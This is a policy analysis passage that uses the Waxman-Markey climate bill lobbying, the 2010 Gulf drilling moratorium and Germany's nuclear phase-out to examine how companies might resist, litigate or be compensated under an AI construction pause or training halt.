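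Kang's study of energy lobbying found that spending has a very small effect on whether a policy becomes law. Lobbying still pays, because the average policy is worth over $500 million to the group lobbying on it, so a change of half a percentage point in its chances is worth $2.5 million. Waxman-Markey may have been exceptional, since it attracted more lobbying than any other policy between 2000 and 2016. An owner of data centers would be unwise to assume that an ordinary campaign could change a bill's chances by 13 percentage points.

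### Who lobbied among the electric utilities

In *Electric utilities and American climate policy*, Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2015) measured each American utility's stake by how much electricity it generated from each fuel, rather than by share prices. A carbon price raises costs most for coal plants, so they counted utilities that used coal as expected losers and those that used renewable energy or natural gas as expected winners.

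Of the 1,655 utilities that Kim and colleagues studied, only 4.9% lobbied on the Waxman-Markey bill under their own names. Utilities with more renewable or gas generation were much more likely to do so, but more coal generation made no detectable difference after accounting for a utility's other power sources. Kim and colleagues also found that utilities that stood to gain from the bill sought provisions that would benefit them individually, while coal users worked through trade associations to stop the whole bill.

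This agrees with Meng and Rode's finding that winners spent more, and it doesn't contradict their finding about effectiveness, which Kim and colleagues did not measure. But it exposes a gap in the share-price method. Meng's draft excluded trade associations, which accounted for only 5% of the spending, because it is hard to tell which companies they represent. If coal users relied on associations, company records understate their lobbying. Trade groups must disclose their lobbying spending but not each member's contribution, as Scientific American notes, so researchers can't easily correct for this.

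Lobbying over an AI pause could follow the same pattern as the utilities' lobbying. For example, Amazon might ask under its own name for an exemption for its unfinished sites, while the Data Center Coalition opposes the whole bill on behalf of its members. Anyone who counted only the companies' own filings would then overestimate the industry's willingness to compromise.

The results were partly different in *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024), a broader study of federal lobbying by listed companies from 2001 to 2025. It found that utilities dependent on coal and gas lobbied more against climate policy. Gas users may have expected to gain in 2009, when gas was replacing coal, and to lose from later policies that aimed to replace gas as well.

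The two studies also identify opponents differently. Leippold and colleagues mostly treat a company as an opponent if its executives gave at least 75% of their party donations to Republicans, so a gas utility with Republican executives would count as an opponent even if it lobbied for the bill. The measure still has some validity, because when Graham withdrew his support, companies that had done more of the lobbying it classed as opposed to the bill saw their shares rise faster than those of others in their industries.

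### Free permits as compensation

Barack Obama had campaigned for president on auctioning every emission permit. Waxman and Markey instead proposed giving most of them away in the early years to win support. The Pew Center calculated that 75% would have been free through 2026, and 60% over the life of the programme.

Free permits compensate a company without removing its reason to cut emissions. If permits cost $15 a ton, a factory that emits a million tons a year would pay $15 million to buy them all. If it received 900,000 permits free, it would pay $1.5 million, but it would still gain $15 for every ton it cut, because it could buy one fewer permit or sell one it didn't need.

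The sponsors set out their plan in May 2009, in a memo by Waxman and Markey (2009), *Proposed Allowance Allocation*.

| Recipient | Share of permits | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local electricity distributors | 30% | Use the value to protect customers from higher prices |
| Independent coal plants and long-term power contracts | 5% | None stated |
| Industries with high energy use and foreign competition | 15% in 2014, then falling | Meant to cover their increased costs |
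| Natural gas distributors | 9% | Use the value to protect customers from higher prices |
| Oil refiners | 2% from 2014 to 2026 | None stated |

The utility industry itself recommended the formula for dividing the electricity permits. According to Mounteer's *Dwelling in the Details* (2009), the version of the bill that passed the House was more generous at first, giving the electricity sector 43.7% of all permits in 2012 and 2013 before its share fell to 35%.

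Investors treated the compensation as valuable. To qualify for free permits, a manufacturing sector generally had to spend more than 5% of the value of its output on energy and face enough foreign trade. Meng (2016), in *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost*, compared otherwise similar companies just above and just below the 5% line. The prospect of the bill had an effect on company value that was 7 to 9 percentage points more favorable above the line than below it.

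It is much less clear whether the permits reduced opposition. Meng found no jump in lobbying spending at the 5% line, a test he used to check that companies hadn't influenced where Congress drew it. But companies on either side of the line might have spent similar amounts for different reasons, with those above it lobbying to keep their permits and those below it lobbying against the bill.

Some large companies supported the bill. Entergy, the utility now building gas plants for Meta, lobbied for it, and the oil company BP backed it while ExxonMobil did not (*Enemy of My Enemy*). But BP belonged to an industry coalition whose draft was the model for the bill, so it may have supported the policy regardless of its share of the permits. A change of four votes would have defeated the bill in the House, so even a small effect from the permits could have been decisive there, but the permits were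 not enough to save the bill in the Senate.

Meng and Rode used their model to test giving more free permits to the companies that lobbied against the bill. In the model, this reduced opposition and made the bill more likely to pass. They acknowledge that the approach could be unpopular and have unintended political effects. For example, if companies knew that opponents would get more permits, supporters would have a reason to oppose the bill too.

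Compensation would be harder to arrange for some kinds of AI pause than for others. A limit on emissions creates valuable permits that the government can hand out. A construction pause could do the same if it allowed a fixed amount of building and gave companies with unfinished sites tradable permits for it. A full halt would create no permits, so taxpayers would have to fund any compensation.

### A small betting market and an eventful year

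The 13-point estimate depends entirely on a very small market. Only 143 people traded the Intrade contract, for a total of $190,000, and one buyer bought 38% of the contracts. Meng tested whether thin trading or the largest traders had distorted his 2014 results and found little sign of it. When he used only five dates with major political news, the estimated loss to listed companies was $160 billion, close to the main figure but far less precise.

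Other possible causes of the bill's failure include the Obama administration's decision to put health care first, the rise of the conservative Tea Party movement and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, whose seat the Democrats then lost. McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, reports that Meng and Rode couldn't be certain how such events had affected the bill. Their records covered only listed companies, which accounted for about 86% of the lobbying spending.

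Even a closer reading of the lobbying forms would not show what the companies wanted. Leippold and colleagues used a language model to classify the descriptions in climate-related filings and found that more than 76% did not clearly indicate which side the company was on.

### What a study of an AI pause bill would need

Researchers would need a betting market on one clearly defined measure. "An AI pause" would be too vague, because Amazon might gain from a construction pause and lose from a full halt. The odds would also have to move substantially. Meng used only days when the contract cost between 20 and 80 cents, since prices outside that range can be biased. A contract on the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would probably cost less than 20 cents while President Trump can veto it.

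The November elections show why the odds matter. Nvidia's market-adjusted return on 4 November was −4.8 percentage points. If the results raised the chance of widespread construction pauses by 20 percentage points, investors expected such pauses to cost Nvidia about 24% of its value. If they raised it by 40 points, the expected cost was 12%. Without a market in those odds, it is impossible to tell from the share price alone which estimate is right.

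Meng worried that a climate bill would affect the whole stock market, so he also benchmarked companies against an index of firms that emitted little carbon. A similar study of AI could use companies that neither build data centers nor sell to them. It would still miss privately owned developers, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026.

Lobbying records might be the hardest data to get for AI, because states have made most of the serious proposals for construction pauses, and Leippold and colleagues found that only 19 states provide meaningful data on lobbying. Their method of identifying opponents by executives' donations would also work poorly for AI, since the industry's largest political networks support candidates from both parties. Researchers would do better to infer each company's side from its share price and to count what it gave to trade associations, if the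 associations disclose those amounts.

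## Gulf drilling in 2010 and German nuclear power as earlier forced halts

The Waxman-Markey bill failed, so its opponents never had to comply with it. But oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico had to stop work after a disaster in 2010, as did nuclear companies in Germany after another in 2011. The American halt was temporary and came without general compensation, while the German one was permanent and the government eventually paid for part of the loss.

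### A halt on new wells

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP off Louisiana, exploded on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, and oil poured into the Gulf for months. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month suspension of most new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The order idled 33 rigs, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, a text from the presidential commission on the spill. The order did not affect the 591 deepwater wells already producing, so it resembled a construction pause more than a full halt.

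Oil companies usually lease rigs from specialist owners. A large floating rig cost about $720,000 a day to lease and run, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by several federal agencies. The agencies assumed that half of an average rig's cost was rent, which the oil company still owed while the rig stood idle. On that assumption, six months' rent for one large rig came to roughly $66 million. The other half went mostly to supplies, materials and services, most of which the oil company could stop buying.

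The rent on drilling rigs worked much like Anthropic's take-or-pay payments. At least one oil company, Anadarko, tried to get out of paying it by declaring force majeure on a rig it had leased from Noble, and Noble sued.

### The Hornbeck lawsuit

The first companies to sue the government were service firms, which had no such rent to protect them. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which owned supply vessels, sued on 7 June, and shipyards and other vessel owners soon joined. Together they employed more than 11,875 people, and customers had already cancelled some of their contracts. The oil companies had more money at stake but also more reason to keep quiet, because they depended on the Interior Department for future leases and the public was furious with their industry.

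Judge Martin Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on 22 June in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010). He found that the service firms would probably succeed in showing that the order was arbitrary, and he questioned whether one rig's failure meant that all rigs were dangerous. Salazar's report implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, but the draft they reviewed had proposed a pause only for exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. Officials hadn't explained why they chose 500 feet, or considered suspending individual rigs until each one met the new safety rules.

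The injunction did little to restart drilling. On 8 July an appeals court declined to suspend the injunction, because the government hadn't shown that any of the halted drilling was likely to resume. Oil companies had little reason to begin an expensive well while officials were preparing a new ban. Salazar issued that ban on 12 July, with fuller reasons, and defined the forbidden drilling by equipment instead of water depth. Feldman later held the Interior Department in contempt for imposing the new ban, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011), but an appeals court reversed him in 2012.

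If a federal agency halted all AI training after an accident at one company, the others could argue, as in the drilling case, that one unsafe airplane doesn't make all airplanes unsafe. They might win, but the agency could write a better order within weeks. The argument would be much weaker against a pause passed by Congress, because Congress doesn't have to justify its laws the way an agency must justify its orders.

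### Jobs forecast and jobs lost

Opponents of the moratorium relied heavily on forecasts of lost jobs. An article circulated by the House Natural Resources Committee (2010) included one such forecast, from a study sponsored by a project of the American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group.

| Forecaster | Area | Jobs lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal drilling regulator | Gulf Coast | 23,000 |
| Economist at Louisiana State University | Gulf Coast | 35,000 |
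| Louisiana's oil and gas association | Gulf Coast | 30,000 to 46,000 |
| Study sponsored by the American Energy Alliance project | Whole country | 12,046 |
| Federal agencies, September 2010 | Gulf Coast | 8,000 to 12,000 |

On 10 September, 41 of the 46 deepwater rigs were still in the Gulf, and the agencies estimated that only about 2,000 of 9,700 rig workers would be laid off or leave. Most early forecasts were based on the assumption that companies would dismiss nearly all their idle rig workers. Employers told the agencies that skilled crews would be expensive to replace, so they kept the crews on and gave some of them maintenance work. They also said they couldn't do this through a much longer halt.

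Even the September figure was an estimate. The agencies divided $1.8 billion of lost spending by $92,136 per job, which gives about 19,500 jobs. They then counted only 40% to 60% of those jobs because the halt was short and the region was receiving large sums for the clean-up.

Local statistics showed almost no damage. In the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on drilling, employment rose 0.7% between April and July, as it did in the state as a whole. In Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, 820 of more than 300,000 people receiving unemployment benefits blamed the moratorium, but that count left out self-employed workers, who couldn't claim benefits. The clean-up could also have hidden many losses, since BP spent over $8 billion on its response in three months while drilling companies cut their spending by about $1 billion. Louisiana officials attacked the agencies' methods and asked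 why nobody had done the analysis before the halt began.

Lobbying can't explain all of the high forecasts, because the government's own regulator made one of them. Forecasters underestimated how much employers would pay to keep scarce workers through a halt with a known end date. They could make the same mistake about an AI pause if they assumed that companies would dismiss every idle engineer. Construction workers are less likely to be kept on, because contractors usually hire them for one project.

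### Louisiana's campaign

Governor Bobby Jindal wrote to President Obama and Salazar on 2 June, and the state's senators met officials. In July more than 10,000 people filled an arena in Lafayette to protest against the moratorium. Senator Mary Landrieu, a Democrat who chaired the Senate's small business committee, held three hearings on it. In the first two, senators heard from dozens of small business owners as well as economists and the Chamber of Commerce, according to *Senate Hearing 111-1172*. Landrieu did some of the organising for these small firms, which Olson's theory predicts will struggle to organise themselves.

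In September she blocked the Senate's vote on Jacob Lew, Obama's nominee for budget director, until the administration lifted or significantly changed the moratorium, CBS News reported. Lew's job had little to do with drilling, but one senator can easily delay a nomination, which gave Louisiana's companies a form of pressure they could not have bought with campaign donations alone.

Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, about seven weeks early, according to JURIST's *US government lifts deepwater drilling moratorium* (2010). *Gulf Drilling Ban Lifted; Salazar Declares "Immediate Crisis" Is Over* (Ludwig, 2010) quotes an Associated Press line attributing the decision to heavy pressure from the industry and Gulf states shortly before elections. The official reasons are also plausible. The July order allowed for an early end if safety improved, and in September new drilling rules came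 out and BP's well was sealed, which freed equipment to deal with another spill. Political pressure therefore shortened the suspension by about seven weeks at most, and perhaps by less.

The companies didn't get seven more weeks of drilling, either, because they first had to comply with the new rules and show that they could contain a blowout. Some called this a "de facto moratorium". Landrieu said she would watch how officials handled permits before she released Lew's nomination (Roll Call's *Landrieu Maintains Hold on Lew Despite End of Drilling Ban* (2010)). She told the Senate on 18 November that she had met Salazar three times in 24 hours and that officials had issued two permits in the past week, according to the Congressional Record. She let the vote go ahead that night.

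At the end of February 2011, nine months after the halt began, the Interior Department approved the first deepwater well of the kind it had suspended. Eleven days earlier, in a case brought by the rig owner Ensco, Judge Feldman had ordered officials to decide on five delayed applications within 30 days. Officials attributed the approval to new equipment for containing blowouts, which the industry had just made available. AI companies that got a construction pause lifted early could face a similar wait for permits, and would then have to lobby the officials who issue them.

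### Germany's two exits

In June 2001, a decade before the Fukushima disaster, German power companies agreed to give up nuclear energy. The deal let each reactor generate a fixed amount of electricity, enough for a working life of about 32 years, according to *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants*, a guide from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. A law of April 2002 put these allowances into effect. It set no closing dates, and companies could transfer unused allowances to newer reactors.

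The allowances compensated the companies in kind, and they won the companies' consent for only a few years. In August 2010 the heads of the four nuclear companies joined other executives in newspaper advertisements calling for longer reactor lives. That autumn a new government extended the lives of the oldest reactors by eight years and the rest by 14.

The extension lasted a few months. After the Fukushima reactors in Japan melted down in March 2011, the German government ordered the oldest reactors to shut for three months. Parliament then cancelled the extension and set a closing date for every reactor. Eight of the 17 had to close in 2011 and the others by the end of 2022, and the law passed with votes from all parties, according to OSW, a Polish research institute.

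### What the companies won

The courts treated the three-month shutdown separately from the permanent exit. RWE, one of the four companies, sued in April 2011, and judges found the closure of its Biblis plant illegal because officials hadn't properly consulted the company, according to DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim*. EnBW doubted the order's legality but said at the time that it wouldn't sue. It later claimed €261 million and lost because it had waited (DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*). E.ON lost a similar claim. If American courts took the same view, AI companies would have to sue at the start of a halt to recover damages, even if they preferred to stay on good terms with the government.

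The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the permanent nuclear exit on 6 December 2016. It found that the law did not expropriate the companies, because nobody acquired what they lost (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016). It also found that Parliament could cancel the extra operating years granted in 2010 without compensating the companies, because they had received those years through a political decision rather than earned them, and had had only a few months to adjust to them.

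But the judges required a remedy for two narrower losses. RWE and Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, could not use up their 2002 allowances before the new closing dates. Several companies had also invested in longer reactor lives between the extension and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the shutdown.

Parliament first tried to compensate companies for these losses in 2018, but the law never took effect because the European Commission had not formally cleared it. The court ruled in 2020 that the scheme was also inadequate because it made companies try to sell unused allowances to rivals without knowing which terms they had to accept to keep their right to compensation (Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020)).

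The government and the companies settled in March 2021. The sums come from the German Environment Ministry's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*.

| Company | For unused allowances | For wasted investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | none |
| RWE | €860 million | €20 million |
| EnBW | none | €80 million |
| E.ON | none | €42.5 million |
| Total | €2,285 million | €142.5 million |

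In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits, including an international arbitration case, and largely gave up the right to bring new ones. The closing date remained 31 December 2022, according to the Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). Three ministries said the agreement "has no consequences for the nuclear phase-out", as Amelang (2021) reported in *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*.

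The total compensation of about €2.4 billion was much less than the companies had hoped to earn. The government paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour of unused allowance. At that price, 12 more years of output from one large reactor generating 10 million megawatt-hours a year would have been worth about €4 billion. E.ON said in 2016 that it had invested several hundred million euros in the extension, according to FluxEnergie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court on the 13th amendment*, but it received €42.5 million.

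Germany's last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, after parliament had kept them open for an extra three and a half months during an energy crisis. By then polls showed that most Germans supported nuclear power (Nuclear News' *Germany completes nuclear phaseout; better news from Finland* (2023)). Bavaria's premier asked for his state to be allowed to run plants itself. But the owners had settled their claims and planned to dismantle the reactors, so they gave little help to politicians who wanted to keep them open.

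### Why the German halt lasted

A visible disaster started both halts, so it can't explain why the German one lasted and the Gulf one didn't. The Constitutional Court accepted that Fukushima, on the other side of the world, had revealed no new danger in German reactors, but held that parliament could still respond to a change in the public's awareness of a high-risk technology. Feldman had faulted American officials for inferring too much from an accident in their own waters. The rulings differed partly because Feldman was reviewing an agency's order and the German court was reviewing a law.

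Public opinion mattered more. No large party backed the German companies in 2011, whereas both parties in Louisiana opposed the moratorium, and Landrieu was willing to obstruct a president of her own party. The costs of the American halt fell heavily on a few places with senators to defend them. A full halt to AI would affect Loudoun County similarly, and Virginia's senators could do what Landrieu did. They would have less reason to if only construction were paused, because the county would still collect tax from its existing data centers.

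Germany's long timetable also weakened opposition to the phase-out. Closing a reactor immediately would have cost its owner many years of income, but by 2022 the remaining reactors were old and the companies had invested in other kinds of power. The Gulf companies never had to find another business, because they expected to be drilling again within months.

Legal protection of property won the German companies money without threatening the exit itself, as RWE said on the day of the 2016 ruling (RWE's *German Federal Constitutional Court rules parts of 13th amendment* (2016)). The money ended the litigation, but it did not buy the companies' consent to the exit, since it came ten years after parliament had voted.

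### Why delay costs chip owners more

Oil left undrilled during a six-month halt can be extracted later, and in 2011 the Obama administration offered to extend the affected leases. A German reactor with a fixed output allowance and no closing date could also have made up for a pause by running later. In both cases, the owner would mainly lose interest on the delayed income. At a 10% discount rate, delaying all of an asset's earnings by a year reduces their present value by about 9%.

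An AI chip can't catch up this way, because newer chips keep reducing what customers will pay for it. Suppose a chip works for six years and earns 30% less each year than the year before. If a full halt removes its first year, the owner loses 39% of the present value of its earnings. The loss would be smaller if the halt also stopped companies from making better chips. Under a construction pause, the loss would apply only to chips waiting for a building.

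Chip owners would therefore need a remedy quickly. Hornbeck won its injunction 15 days after it sued, while RWE and Vattenfall waited about five years for a ruling and over four more for a settlement. Amazon could wait that long for compensation, but CoreWeave, with its heavy debts, probably couldn't. A government could offer a low payment early, and the financially weakest companies would have to consider it.

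### Buying out the losers

A government could try to avoid a lobbying fight by offering compensation before it orders a halt. Companies that built data centers lawfully, often with tax breaks, have a reasonable claim not to bear the whole cost of protecting everyone else. An owner who expects full payment also has little reason to lobby against the halt. The German contract is a possible model. Under it, the companies gave up their lawsuits in exchange for a fixed price per unit of lost output. For AI, the unit could be one hour of one chip's time. At a hypothetical price of $1.50 per chip-hour, after subtracting savings on electricity, taxpayers would pay a site with 100,000 chips about $1.3 billion for a one-year halt.

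The main objection to promising compensation is that it encourages companies to build more of what the government may later have to shut. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro made this argument about land in 1984. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion to build and would earn $12 billion above its running costs, but there is a 25% chance that a halt will make it worthless. Its expected earnings are $9 billion, so a sensible company wouldn't build it. If the government promises to refund the construction cost after a halt, the expected earnings rise to $11.5 billion and the company goes ahead. In this example, a promise to refund more than 40% of the cost would change the decision.

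If a government refuses all compensation, officials don't have to count the owners' losses as a cost, so they may order a halt too readily or let it run too long. Companies that expect no compensation might also hurry to build, hoping that an industry with more capital would be harder to shut down.

Germany's Constitutional Court allowed nuclear companies to recover money they had invested before the notice of 16 March 2011, but not money they invested after it. An American law could similarly compensate companies only for chips and buildings they had paid for by a set date. That date would have to be no later than the proposal's publication, or companies would rush to spend while Congress debated. The cut-off would not discourage earlier building, though, if investors already expected compensation.

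The German judges protected investments made in 2010 and 2011 because parliament had just encouraged them. By that reasoning, a government that promoted data centers and then banned them would owe more compensation than one that had warned investors for years. American owners couldn't count on such a ruling, because US courts have rarely awarded compensation for temporary bans.

A buyout on the German model would also leave out suppliers. The court held that the right to property generally doesn't protect a company's market opportunities, and the orders Nvidia would lose in a pause are opportunities of this kind. In the Gulf, suppliers were the first to sue over the drilling halt. If the government paid only the owners of data centers, Nvidia would still oppose the pause.

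Workers would be much cheaper to compensate. BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers who lost income because of the moratorium, with payments capped at $30,000 each. Paying that much to each of the 1,500 people building a large data center would cost $45 million, and it might persuade some of their unions to stay out of the lobbying over a pause.
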